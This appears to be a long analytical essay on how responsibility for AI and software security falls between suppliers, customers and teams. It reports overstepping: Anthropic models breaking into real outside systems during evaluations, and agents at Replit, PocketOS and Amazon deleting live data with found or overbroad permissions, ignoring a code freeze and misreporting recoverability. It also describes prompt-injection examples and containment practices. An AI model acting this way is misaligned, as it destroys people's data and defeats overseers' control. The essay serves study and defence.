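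By contrast, Witty readily said that the decision to pay the ransom was his, and called it one of the hardest he had ever made. Large companies usually know who must decide in a crisis, but they may have nobody clearly responsible for routine work such as checking the login pages of a newly acquired business.

### A test account behind a hiring chatbot

All three breaches involved ordinary software, which AI products also run on. Many McDonald's restaurants in the United States screen job applicants through McHire, a website with a chatbot called Olivia. Paradox.ai supplies both. The site stores the contact details and answers that applicants give the chatbot.

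Communications of the ACM reports that Paradox.ai set up a test account in 2019 and left it in place, and Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes the account as abandoned since that year. Its username and password were both "123456". Closing unused accounts and replacing default passwords are among the oldest rules in computer security. It is less clear than in the other cases what Paradox.ai's own policies required, though the company accepted responsibility for the failure.

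In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, spent about half an hour examining McHire. They first tried prompt injection on the chatbot, but *McDonald’s AI Hiring chatbot Olivia by Paradox.ai Security Incident*, an analysis by the security vendor Adversa AI, describes these attempts as uneventful. They then followed a login link meant for Paradox.ai's staff, tried the default credentials and reached an administrator's console.

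A second weakness made the account far more dangerous. The application returned any applicant's record that a user requested by number, without checking whether the user was allowed to see it. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference. The researchers could open one stranger's application after another by counting down from 64,185,742. The site did not limit how many records they requested, require a second proof of identity or raise an alarm.

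The two weaknesses involve different duties. The application may never have had a proper check on who could read which record, and its developers were responsible for adding one. Closing the test account was a maintenance task. Whoever created the account in 2019 presumably knew it existed, but that knowledge helps little years later unless somebody keeps a list of accounts and has to review it. Published reports do not establish whether Paradox.ai had assigned that review to anyone. Nobody may have been responsible for it, or the person responsible may have had the necessary access and neglected the work.

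Krebs on Security (2025) reports that 64 million records were exposed, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Some reports refer to 64 million applicants, but there may be fewer applicants than records because one person may have applied more than once. The researchers could also read applicants' conversations with the chatbot, according to SC Media's *McDonald’s ‘McHire’ chatbot records accessed via ‘123456’ password*. Paradox.ai said it was confident from its records that no third party except the researchers had used the account, that its other clients' systems were unaffected, and that no sensitive information such as Social Security numbers was exposed. If the company is right, the records were exposed but not stolen, because two researchers happened to find the account first.

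Carroll and Curry investigated and found two technical faults, a default login and an unprotected interface to the records. Both were in the software around the chatbot, not in the model. No one tricked Olivia into revealing anything, and the same login page would have exposed the same contact details if applicants had filled in a plain web form.

Some commentary still blamed AI. In the SC Media article, Kobi Nissan, who runs the company MineOS, presents the incident as a reminder of what happens when companies rush to deploy AI without proper oversight. Haste does not seem to explain an account that had been open since 2019. The AI Incident Database's *McDonald’s AI hiring tool’s password ‘123456’ exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025) is more exact, since it identifies the default login and the faulty interface. But anyone who counts entries in that database as evidence about the safety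 of models will wrongly include this one.

### Why testing the model is not enough

Suppose McDonald's had asked a specialist firm to assess Olivia before the incident, and the firm had tested only the model, perhaps by trying to make the chatbot insult applicants, reject them unfairly or repeat one person's details to another. Olivia might have passed, though Carroll and Curry's brief attempts at prompt injection do not prove that it would have. The firm's report would then have been accurate, but a guessable password would still have given access to 64 million records. The grade that Galdon Clavell and colleagues gave GPT-4-0314 has the same limit, because it does not measure whether email addresses can be exposed through a database query.

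The kind of application audit that Mökander and colleagues proposed would come closer, but only if the auditor looked beyond the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Someone who followed every link on the site would reach the staff login within minutes.

Ordinary security teams have well-tested methods for handling passwords, patches and access checks, so it is sensible to leave that work to them and have AI specialists spend their time on the problems only they can solve. But this protects applicants only if somebody has recently done the security work on that particular product and the person who approves the deployment has seen the result. Otherwise, the AI assessors and the security team can each leave checking the login page to the other. No evidence suggests that this happened at Paradox.ai, but a buyer who received only a favourable report on the model could not rule it out.

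An assessment of an AI product therefore has to state what it left out. A report on Olivia's model should have listed the staff login, the stored conversations and the interface to the applicants' records as untested, so that McDonald's could ask who had tested them and when. The date matters because a test in 2018 would have missed an account created later, and a certificate valid on the day of a test may expire the following month.

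## Duties divided between a supplier and its customer

Paradox.ai supplied McHire and McDonald's restaurants used it, so both companies had a reason to care about the staff login page. The furniture retailer and the supplier of its language model are in a similar position. Within a company, a manager senior to both departments can assign someone a duty that neither department has, but two separate companies have no such manager. A contract can assign the duty instead, but only if somebody thought of it when drafting the contract. Many suppliers therefore publish a *shared responsibility* model, which divides security or safety duties between the supplier and its customers.

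### How cloud providers divide the work

The idea of dividing duties between a supplier and its customer comes from cloud computing, in which a company rents computers, storage and software over the internet instead of running its own. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest suppliers, AWS secures the buildings, hardware, networks and underlying software, and the customer secures whatever it puts on them. AWS calls its own share security "of" the cloud and the customer's share security "in" the cloud.

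The division of duties depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine (a share of a computer that behaves like a whole one) has to patch its operating system and configure its firewall. When a customer uses AWS's file storage, AWS maintains the operating system, but the customer still has to decide who may open which files.

AWS describes some controls, such as patching, as "shared", meaning that AWS and the customer each handle their own part. AWS patches its infrastructure, and customers patch their own systems. Customers could easily misread "shared" to mean that AWS will help with their patches, and so leave them undone.

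In a 2020 *Joint Statement* issued through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), US bank regulators warned that managers who fail to understand the division of duties may increase the risk of a security breach. They advised banks to specify in the contract who configures access rights, who monitors security and who installs updates. They also told managers not to assume that controls exist just because a system runs in the cloud. Whatever service a bank buys, it keeps overall responsibility for protecting its customers' data. The regulators offered this as good practice and imposed no new rules.

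A published shared responsibility model cannot be specific to each customer's systems or staff. AWS tells customers to work out how the division applies to them, because this depends on the services they choose and the laws that bind them. The customer's first duty is therefore to read the model and assign each item to someone, which a company can fail to do before it has configured anything.

### Adding AI to the division

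Microsoft has extended its model for dividing cloud responsibilities to AI, using three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model. The application layer is the product people see and its connections to data and other software. The usage layer covers how people use the product, including their training and access rights. With a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft secures the platform and most of the application, and the customer manages usage and its own data. A customer that builds an application on Microsoft's AI platform must also secure that application. If the customer brings its own model and rents only the computers, it must secure the model too.

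Microsoft's general rule is that whoever performs a task is responsible for its security. This is sensible when somebody performs the task, but it doesn't assign responsibility for a task that nobody performs, such as comparing the furniture retailer's two refund limits. Microsoft adds that a provider may offer some controls as settings for the customer to configure. Each new setting adds to the customer's duties, and the customer has to notice that it exists.

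The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, divides duties in more detail. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) has five layers and eight kinds of party, including suppliers of data and of software for building agents. The table summarises CoSAI's duties for three of these parties. It uses "application provider" for what CoSAI calls the application developer, the company that builds a product on a model.

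| Matter | Model provider | Application provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the model | Test the model, document known weaknesses and disclose new ones | Check inputs and filter outputs | Report problems that appear in use |
| Data | Verify the sources and licensing of training data | Limit the assistant to the data its task needs | Classify data and decide which of it the assistant may use |
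| Tools | Support the application provider | Build limits on what each tool can reach | Set business rules and monitor how the assistant uses tools |
| Human intervention | No specific duty | Build a way for a person to step in | Decide when staff should step in, and train them |

CoSAI illustrates the division with an example in which an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and extract personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting that weakness. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping the damage from spreading to other customers, and the application provider for the safeguards and data permissions that should have kept the chatbot away from the records. The deployer should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could access and prepared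 for an incident. CoSAI wants investigators to ask which layer's controls failed and who must repair each one, because otherwise each company will blame another.

That is an improvement on arguing about fault after the event, but it works best for failures that break down into components, and the furniture retailer's problem does not. The retailer built its assistant on a rented model, so it holds both roles in the last two columns of the table. Under CoSAI's division of duties, the application provider is responsible for the limit in the refund tool, and the deployer is responsible for the limit in the refund policy. CoSAI does not list the task of comparing the two limits, although it does expect the deployer's governance staff to evaluate in general how well security measures work.

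CoSAI's central principle is that every activity should have exactly one accountable party, but its summary matrix does not follow this principle. In many places the customer's entry is "Shared". For a system the customer runs on rented infrastructure, the matrix marks all five layers as both customer-owned and provider-managed. The appendix tables resolve much of this contradiction by giving the two sides different tasks, but a manager who read only the summary could still conclude that the supplier was handling everything.

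The principle also weakens as systems become more independent. Under CoSAI's division, the user or the user's organisation is accountable for an agent that acts only when a person starts each step, and the application provider is accountable for one that works under approval or supervision. For agents that run on their own in all but exceptional cases, the application provider and the supplier of the agent software share accountability, while the deployer is accountable for the agents' boundaries, so no single party is accountable for the conduct of the least supervised systems.

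These documents are also voluntary and incomplete. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had not yet published an AI version of its shared responsibility model. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is another industry attempt to allocate controls. The EU AI Act assigns some duties along the supply chain by law.

### A clean audit with a duty missing

Most customers cannot inspect their suppliers. Instead, the supplier hires an independent auditor to examine its controls and gives the report to its customers, so one examination can serve hundreds of them. The report often takes a standard form, called a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report.

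However, some of the supplier's objectives depend on what its customers do. The report therefore lists *complementary user entity controls*, measures the supplier assumes each customer has in place. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that customers must implement these controls for the supplier to achieve its control objectives.

Suppose the furniture retailer pays an outside service to store the assistant's conversations with shoppers. One of the supplier's objectives is that only authorised people can read them. The supplier promises to close a user's account within a day of learning that the user has left the retailer. The retailer must tell the supplier when somebody leaves, which the supplier's report lists as a customer's control.

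The auditor picks forty requests to close accounts from the past year, finds that the supplier met the deadline every time, and issues a clean opinion, meaning that the auditor found the controls suitable and effective. None of the forty requests came from the retailer. Its personnel department thinks the web team tells the supplier when an employee leaves, but the web team does not hear about departures, so former employees can still log in and read customers' conversations.

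The auditor made no mistake, because its opinion was on the supplier's controls and it never saw the retailer's staff records. The list of assumptions included the missing duty, but somebody at the retailer had to read the list, assign each item to a suitable person and check that the person did it. If the employee who receives the report looks only for the word "unqualified", the auditors' term for a clean opinion, the retailer files the report as evidence that access is under control.

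Professional auditors have made this kind of error. The Center for Audit Quality's *B/D Alert #5* (2017) gives examples from government-mandated inspections of the firms that audit US brokers and dealers. Some auditors had obtained a supplier's report without evaluating it. Others had not tested whether the customer-side controls named in the report worked in practice. Inspectors also found auditors who had no evidence about necessary controls at the supplier's own suppliers, or who had not properly examined a gap between the months the report covered and the months under audit. The alert does not report how often auditors made these errors.

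In a larger example, some US Department of Defense agencies process payments and records for the rest of the department, and commission SOC reports as an outside supplier would. The department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the department had obtained clean opinions on half of these reports, but had not prioritised designing and implementing effective complementary user controls and did not communicate consistently with the users. This happened even though the supplier and the customer both answer to the same secretary of defence.

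### Capital One and AWS

Capital One, one of the largest banks in the United States, was an early and enthusiastic cloud customer, and AWS advertised it as a success story. In March 2019 an intruder copied the personal data of about 106 million customers and credit-card applicants from the bank's storage on AWS. The case did not involve AI, but it is useful for examining a shared responsibility model in detail because a regulator, AWS, two senators and academic researchers have all said who should have done what.

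Novaes Neto, Madnick and colleagues reconstruct the attack from court records and technical reports in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*. The bank had misconfigured a web application firewall, a program meant to block harmful requests to a website. Through it, the intruder got one of the bank's servers to send a request on her behalf to an internal AWS service that issues temporary credentials. This technique is called server-side request forgery. The credentials allowed her to list and copy the bank's stored files, and she used them to reach more than 700 storage folders and take nearly 30 gigabytes of data.

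AWS had secured the buildings, the machines and the storage service. Under its published model of responsibilities, its customer, the bank Capital One, was responsible for the firewall settings and permissions. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes an August 2019 letter in which Stephen Schmidt, AWS's chief security officer, blamed a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". He denied that request forgery was the primary factor.

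US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren disagreed. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a release from Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon knew or should have known that AWS was vulnerable to request forgery, and that its competitors had dealt with the threat several years earlier. They concluded that Amazon shared some responsibility for the theft and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate.

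Both sides could be right, since they are talking about different duties. Only Capital One could narrow its permissions, and only AWS could change how the credential service responded to a suspicious request. The published model makes the customer responsible for configuration, but it does not specify how far the supplier must protect customers from a mistake it can foresee many of them making. AWS was better placed than any single bank to see that pattern of mistakes.

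The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the conduct of the customer, Capital One. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020). In or around 2015, according to the OCC, the bank failed to establish effective processes for assessing risk before it moved its operations to the cloud. It also lacked suitable network controls, adequate protection against data loss and an effective way of dealing with alerts. The OCC also found that the bank's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses in the cloud environment and did not effectively report the ones they found to the board's audit committee. When the auditors did raise certain concerns, the board failed to hold managers accountable for acting on them. The OCC (2020) also fined the bank $80 million.

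A Capital One executive had given a very different account the year before the breach, saying that groups from across the company had built a risk framework for the cloud before the bank moved anything there. Novaes Neto and colleagues take his statement from AWS's publicity. Both accounts could be true, since Capital One could have had a framework that looked thorough in 2015 and still lacked an effective process for checking whether a given firewall or permission conformed to it.

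Novaes Neto and colleagues identify one such mismatch at Capital One. They conclude that the bank managed identities and credentials but did not apply the principle of least privilege, under which each account gets only the access it needs. The bank's logs also recorded the intruder's commands, but nobody acted on them. Capital One learned of the theft from an outsider's email in July, about four months after it happened. The researchers worked from public documents, so their conclusions about the bank's internal controls are inferences, though reasonable ones.

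The Capital One case is only weak evidence of a gap in responsibility between supplier and customer. The division of duties was public, the bank had the authority and means to change its own settings, and its internal auditors had seen some of the weaknesses. For those weaknesses, the OCC mainly describes a failure to act by people who knew about them. The weaknesses that internal audit missed are better candidates for such a gap, but the OCC did not specify in its order which staff should have found them, or whether anybody had that job.

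The OCC's remedies were more specific than its findings. The bank had to name the person responsible for each correction, list its cloud controls, test them against that list, and either close each gap or formally accept the risk. The board had to make sure staff had enough training and authority to carry out their duties. These requirements cover three of the four conditions for owning a duty, and better reporting to the board was meant to supply the fourth, sight. The OCC later released the bank from the order, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

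### The tokens in a chat integration

Many AI products involve a third company. Drift, a chat product from the American software firm Salesloft, uses AI to talk to visitors on a business's website. It can save information from these conversations in the business's account at Salesforce, which hosts sales and customer records. To do this, it needs an access token, a string of characters that lets one program use another without a password. A token generally works for anyone who presents it, until it expires or somebody revokes it.

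In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from the Drift chatbot to copy records out of the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. As with McHire, this did not require deceiving the chatbot. Google's threat-intelligence team reported that the attackers then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, more than a week after the copying began.

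Each company could help limit and monitor the use of the tokens. Salesloft had to store them safely. Salesforce ran the system that accepted them and recorded their use. The customer decided whether to connect Drift, could restrict what the connection could read, and could watch for unusual downloads. The identity-management company Okta reported that attackers tried to use its token and failed because Okta had restricted the network addresses from which the token would work.

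Okta's experience makes it hard to argue that customers were helpless, but it does not show that the other customers had made anyone responsible for protecting them. If the furniture retailer's marketing department had installed Drift to attract business buyers, it would have chosen the product and approved the connection with sales in mind. The security team could have restricted the token, but might not have known that it existed. Salesloft and Salesforce could each have assumed that the customer was managing its own connections, since that is the customer's job under the usual division of duties.

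### Accuracy inside the shop

A supplier can also leave the customer to find out whether a product works. In December 2023 the FTC brought a complaint against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of the system's accuracy, and that Rite Aid did not test the accuracy before using the system. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers whom the system had wrongly matched. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, describing the programme as a pilot that it had ended years earlier, but agreed to a settlement that included a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security.

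The disclaimer was not secret, and a supplier has a fair argument for including one. Accuracy depends on the cameras, the lighting and the quality of the photographs that store staff add to the list of suspects, none of which the supplier controls. A test in the supplier's laboratory would not have measured the error rate in a particular store, so the system had to be tested where people were using it. Rite Aid had the stores, the staff and the authority to do that.

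The failure was therefore in validation at the place of use. Once the supplier had declined to vouch for the system's accuracy, the duty to validate it clearly belonged to Rite Aid rather than the supplier. It is less certain that the duty belonged to anyone within Rite Aid. A lawyer could have read the disclaimer as a question of who pays if something goes wrong, while the security managers who installed the system assumed it was accurate because the company had bought it. A clause that shifts legal risk to the customer can also give the customer an operational task, and the person who signs the contract is often not the one who would have to carry it out.

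### A test environment connected to the internet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, tests how well each new model can attack computer systems before releasing it. It buys some of these tests from outside firms, including Irregular, which supplied simulated networks for the models to attack. Anthropic was the customer in this arrangement, although it had also made the models. The events took place in evaluations, not in a customer's deployment, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models.

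Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model broke into the real systems of outside organisations during an exercise on simulated networks. Anthropic had asked the models to retrieve a hidden piece of data and told them that they had no internet access. Irregular's machines did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither of them knew about.

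Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. In four of those runs, the model had attacked the same organisation. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations about the incidents on 27 July. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

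Six of the 141,006 runs ended in a break-in. That count does not show how often a test machine was online when it should not have been, which is the better measure of the failure between the companies.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, in a further set of runs with internet access that it came across while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. That brought the total to seven runs, all in environments that the same partner had built. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. The January incident shows that at least one environment was online that month, but neither company discovered the problem until July.

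Either company could have found the problem sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. Both companies could also have reviewed the transcripts or network records more thoroughly. An engineer could have tested for internet access in seconds by trying to open a public website from one of the test machines.

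Both companies also had the means to make such a check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, but that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It also admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had needed, among other things, a process for verifying that a sealed environment was in fact sealed.

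This is the section's best candidate for an unowned gap. A necessary duty was easy to identify beforehand and either company could have performed it, but Anthropic seems to have had no process for assigning it to anyone. Irregular may have assigned it, since Anthropic has not described what each company believed the other would do. An engineer at Irregular may have been responsible for sealing the machines and got a setting wrong. In that case the failure was a mistake by the person responsible, though Anthropic would still have had nobody to catch it. Irregular is investigating, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to conduct a separate investigation.

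Anthropic's view of the causes has changed since July. At first it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether the targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models' faults make the missing check more serious, because the isolation was there for cases where a model behaves badly.

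Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a good decision because two companies that first settle how much blame each deserves can leave the environment unfixed while they argue. If each instead makes every repair it can, they will duplicate some checks, but that is a smaller problem than each company again relying on the other to do them.

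This approach has limits because Anthropic cannot configure other organisations' machines. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, before resuming them, asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic now expects partners to run these evaluations without internet access by default and to verify this before each one. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision beforehand, and confirm that the exercise can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out. Each prompt should list what is in and out of scope, and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions that may be false.

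During the run, a monitor configured with the permitted scope should end any exercise that goes outside it and alert a person. Anthropic follows the same practices for its own evaluations. At least on paper, someone at each partner is now responsible for checking the connection. However, the published practices do not require the partner to send Anthropic the result of each check, so Anthropic could again be the last to learn that someone had skipped one.

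## AI agents whose permissions no one approved

Anthropic had told its models that they had no access to the internet, but the test machines were connected to it. At an ordinary company, too, instructions influence what an AI agent tries to do, but the agent can do anything its permissions allow. Companies have long given permissions to employees and to programs that repeat fixed steps. An agent plans its own steps, so it may use a permission in a way that the person who granted it never considered.

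### How an agent acquires authority

Suppose a web developer at the furniture retailer installs a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on her computer. The agent works through her account instead of having its own, so it can read every file she can read and change every system she is logged in to. Her manager gave her that access without considering whether a program should have it too.

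The agent may also find credentials that its user has forgotten. For example, a shop owner may have saved an access token in a folder two years ago so that a small script could update the shop's opening hours. The token also allows its holder to delete the shop's web pages, which didn't matter while only the script used it. An agent that meets an error and searches the computer for a workaround can find the token and use it within seconds.

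Each of these permissions was reasonable on its own, because the developer needed to read her own files and the script needed the token. Together, the permissions let the agent delete live web pages. Nobody at the retailer approved that combination or keeps a list that would include it.

An agent that a company designs deliberately can also accumulate permissions. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a personnel agent that explains the parental-leave policy, calculates whether an employee qualifies, suggests a plan and starts the leave request. James Cook, a senior partner at IBM, told Aquino that a company needs to be clear whether HR, IT, compliance or the process owner is responsible if the agent gets something wrong. Each department could approve its own step without anyone approving an agent that performs all four steps.

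Security teams may miss such combinations because the threat lists they work from mostly assume an attacker. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP's 2026 list for AI agents has an entry for "Rogue Agents" and mentions incidents with no attacker, but only as edge cases. Cyera sells data-security products and has an interest in finding a neglected danger, but no attacker was involved in any of the four incidents below.

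### Instructions and enforced limits

An *instruction* is text that tells an agent what to do or avoid. An *enforced limit* is a restriction in the surrounding system that applies no matter what the agent attempts, such as an account that cannot delete anything. The people using an agent are normally responsible for its instructions, which they write in a chat or in a file of project rules, and the tool's supplier adds standing instructions. The administrators of the system the agent acts on are normally responsible for the enforced limits, though they can choose only from the settings its supplier has built. A manager can therefore forbid something in writing without any administrator hearing about it.

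In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the company SaaStr, was working on a twelve-day project to build an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from ordinary written requests. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a temporary order to make no changes. SFist (2025) reports that it also disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

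A code freeze works fairly well among human programmers, who understand why it matters and may lose their jobs for ignoring it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a chat with a program that still had permission to change the database. According to The Stack, he complained on X that the tool "ignores all orders".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund, and NDTV quotes him promising a post-mortem. According to Tom's Hardware, he also announced automatic separation of development and live databases, which he told users would "prevent this categorically". Fortune (2025) reports that Replit was also developing a "planning-only" mode, in which users could work with the agent without risking live code.

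Those repairs imply that Lemkin had the authority to declare a freeze but no setting to enforce it. Only Replit could build one. It is less clear that no one was responsible for providing it, because a product team at Replit may well have had the duty and everything it needed to do so, but not finished the work.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data manually. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes a rollback that covers database changes. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is no more trustworthy than its advice about recovery, because a language model can write a plausible account of its actions whether or not the account is true.

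Instructions do not limit what an agent can do, even when they come from an expert. Landymore reports in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an agent control of her personal computer. The agent nearly emptied her email inbox while she was telling it to stop.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch.

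The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a delete command. The volume contained the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Aquino adds that the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments.

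Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. He writes that he did not know this and would never have stored the token if he had.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The newest backup he could find was three months old. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

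Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Railway kept separate disaster backups, which Crane evidently did not know about while his customers were copying bookings out of old emails.

Four parties could each have prevented the deletion or reduced the harm. The table gives each party's public position. Leib's report for ABC News includes no reply from Cursor or Anthropic to its requests for comment.

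| Party | Controls it could have applied | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep the token out of the agent's reach; keep recent backups with another company | Crane says he followed the suppliers' advice, and blames Cursor and Railway |
| Cursor, the coding tool | Require a person's approval for every destructive command | None in Leib's report; Crane quotes Cursor documentation that advertises guardrails against such commands |
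| Anthropic, the model provider | Train the model to stop and ask before an irreversible step | None in Leib's report |
| Railway, the hosting company | Offer tokens limited to one kind of task; delay every deletion | Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" with a full-access token, and says Railway has fixed the old route it used |

Crane writes that every Railway token gives complete control. But in Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including a single-project token that a customer can restrict to one environment. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

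A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted to manage web domains, presumably including live ones, and Abdelwahab does not describe a project token that can change domains but not delete storage. Crane's complaint that he could not limit a token to one kind of operation is therefore still valid.

Railway has a weaker case on the deletion itself. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly to Railway's systems, the volume was deleted at once. Railway had recognised that customers needed the delay but had not applied it to commands sent by programs. When Crane first raised the alarm, Cooper replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", so he apparently believed that Railway's systems prevented it.

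Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request. Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for AI tools, with short-lived access and a fixed set of operations. The fixed set restricts only agents that use this connection, and PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in a file, so Abdelwahab's claim that these measures make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

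The backups and the token involve different failures of ownership. The missing backup copy looks like an oversight by Crane, who had the authority and presumably the means to keep one elsewhere. He also had access to Railway's documentation, which he quotes as warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", although he considers the warning buried.

The token is a better candidate for a gap that no one was responsible for. Crane could have removed it, but did not know how powerful it was. Railway knew what its tokens could do, but could not see where Crane had saved this one or that an agent could read the file. Customers are usually responsible for managing permissions, and Cursor has taken that view in a separate dispute. LayerX, a security company, told Cursor that add-on programs could read users' credentials. LayerX reports that Cursor said users were responsible for defining a trust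 boundary, but giving users that duty does not give them the knowledge to perform it.

### A misconfigured role at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to AWS Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours in one of two AWS regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on the incident, based on four people familiar with the matter.

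Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that no customers had enquired about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that users configure which actions it can take, and that it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved.

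The Financial Times reported that Amazon treated its agents as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers made the changes without needing the second person's approval that was normally required. Amazon's explanation is consistent with this. Amazon is right that access was a cause, because a narrower role would have prevented the deletion whatever tool the engineer used.

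The agent's involvement may not have been a coincidence. A role with too many permissions can be harmless for years if the people who hold it know which ones not to use. Giving the same role to an agent removes that protection, because the agent may treat deleting a live system as a reasonable way to fix it.

The term "user error" also leaves unclear who made the error. The engineer who started Kiro may have had no part in configuring the role, and Amazon has not said who expected the permissions to be narrower or who should have checked them. Its post-mortem is internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone was responsible for that check.

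After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This fits the claim of user error quite well, since a second reviewer is an ordinary precaution against an engineer's mistakes, though The Decoder argues that adding the requirement only after the incident casts doubt on that claim. TechTarget treats the outage as a sign that even Amazon's own staff had not always reviewed the agent's work.

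Other evidence raises more doubt about Amazon's account of AI's role. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was deleted before the meeting where the document was to be used. According to Landymore, that meeting was about disruption to Amazon's online shop, so the deletion does not establish what caused the December outage. Amazon employees also told the Financial Times that another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second outage, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

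### Advice from an agent at Meta

An agent can also cause harm through a person who has permissions it lacks. In March 2026 The Information reported that a Meta engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

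Meta confirmed the incident but denied that anyone had mishandled user data. A spokesperson quoted by Landymore said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the colleague knew the answer came from a bot, and would have avoided the problem if they had known better or made other checks.

As Meta says, a person changed who could see the data, but the agent also acted when it posted unapproved advice where engineers look for answers. The colleague who followed that advice could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) notes that, according to an employee, other security issues contributed to the severity. This is plausible, because one engineer following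 a bad answer should not be able to expose so much data.

Meta could have enforced a limit at either step. Requiring the first engineer's approval before the agent could post might have kept the advice off the forum. Requiring a second person's approval for any change that widened access to user data would have protected against bad advice from humans as well. Meta has not said publicly who was responsible for either limit, or whether anyone was.

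### How many incidents there are

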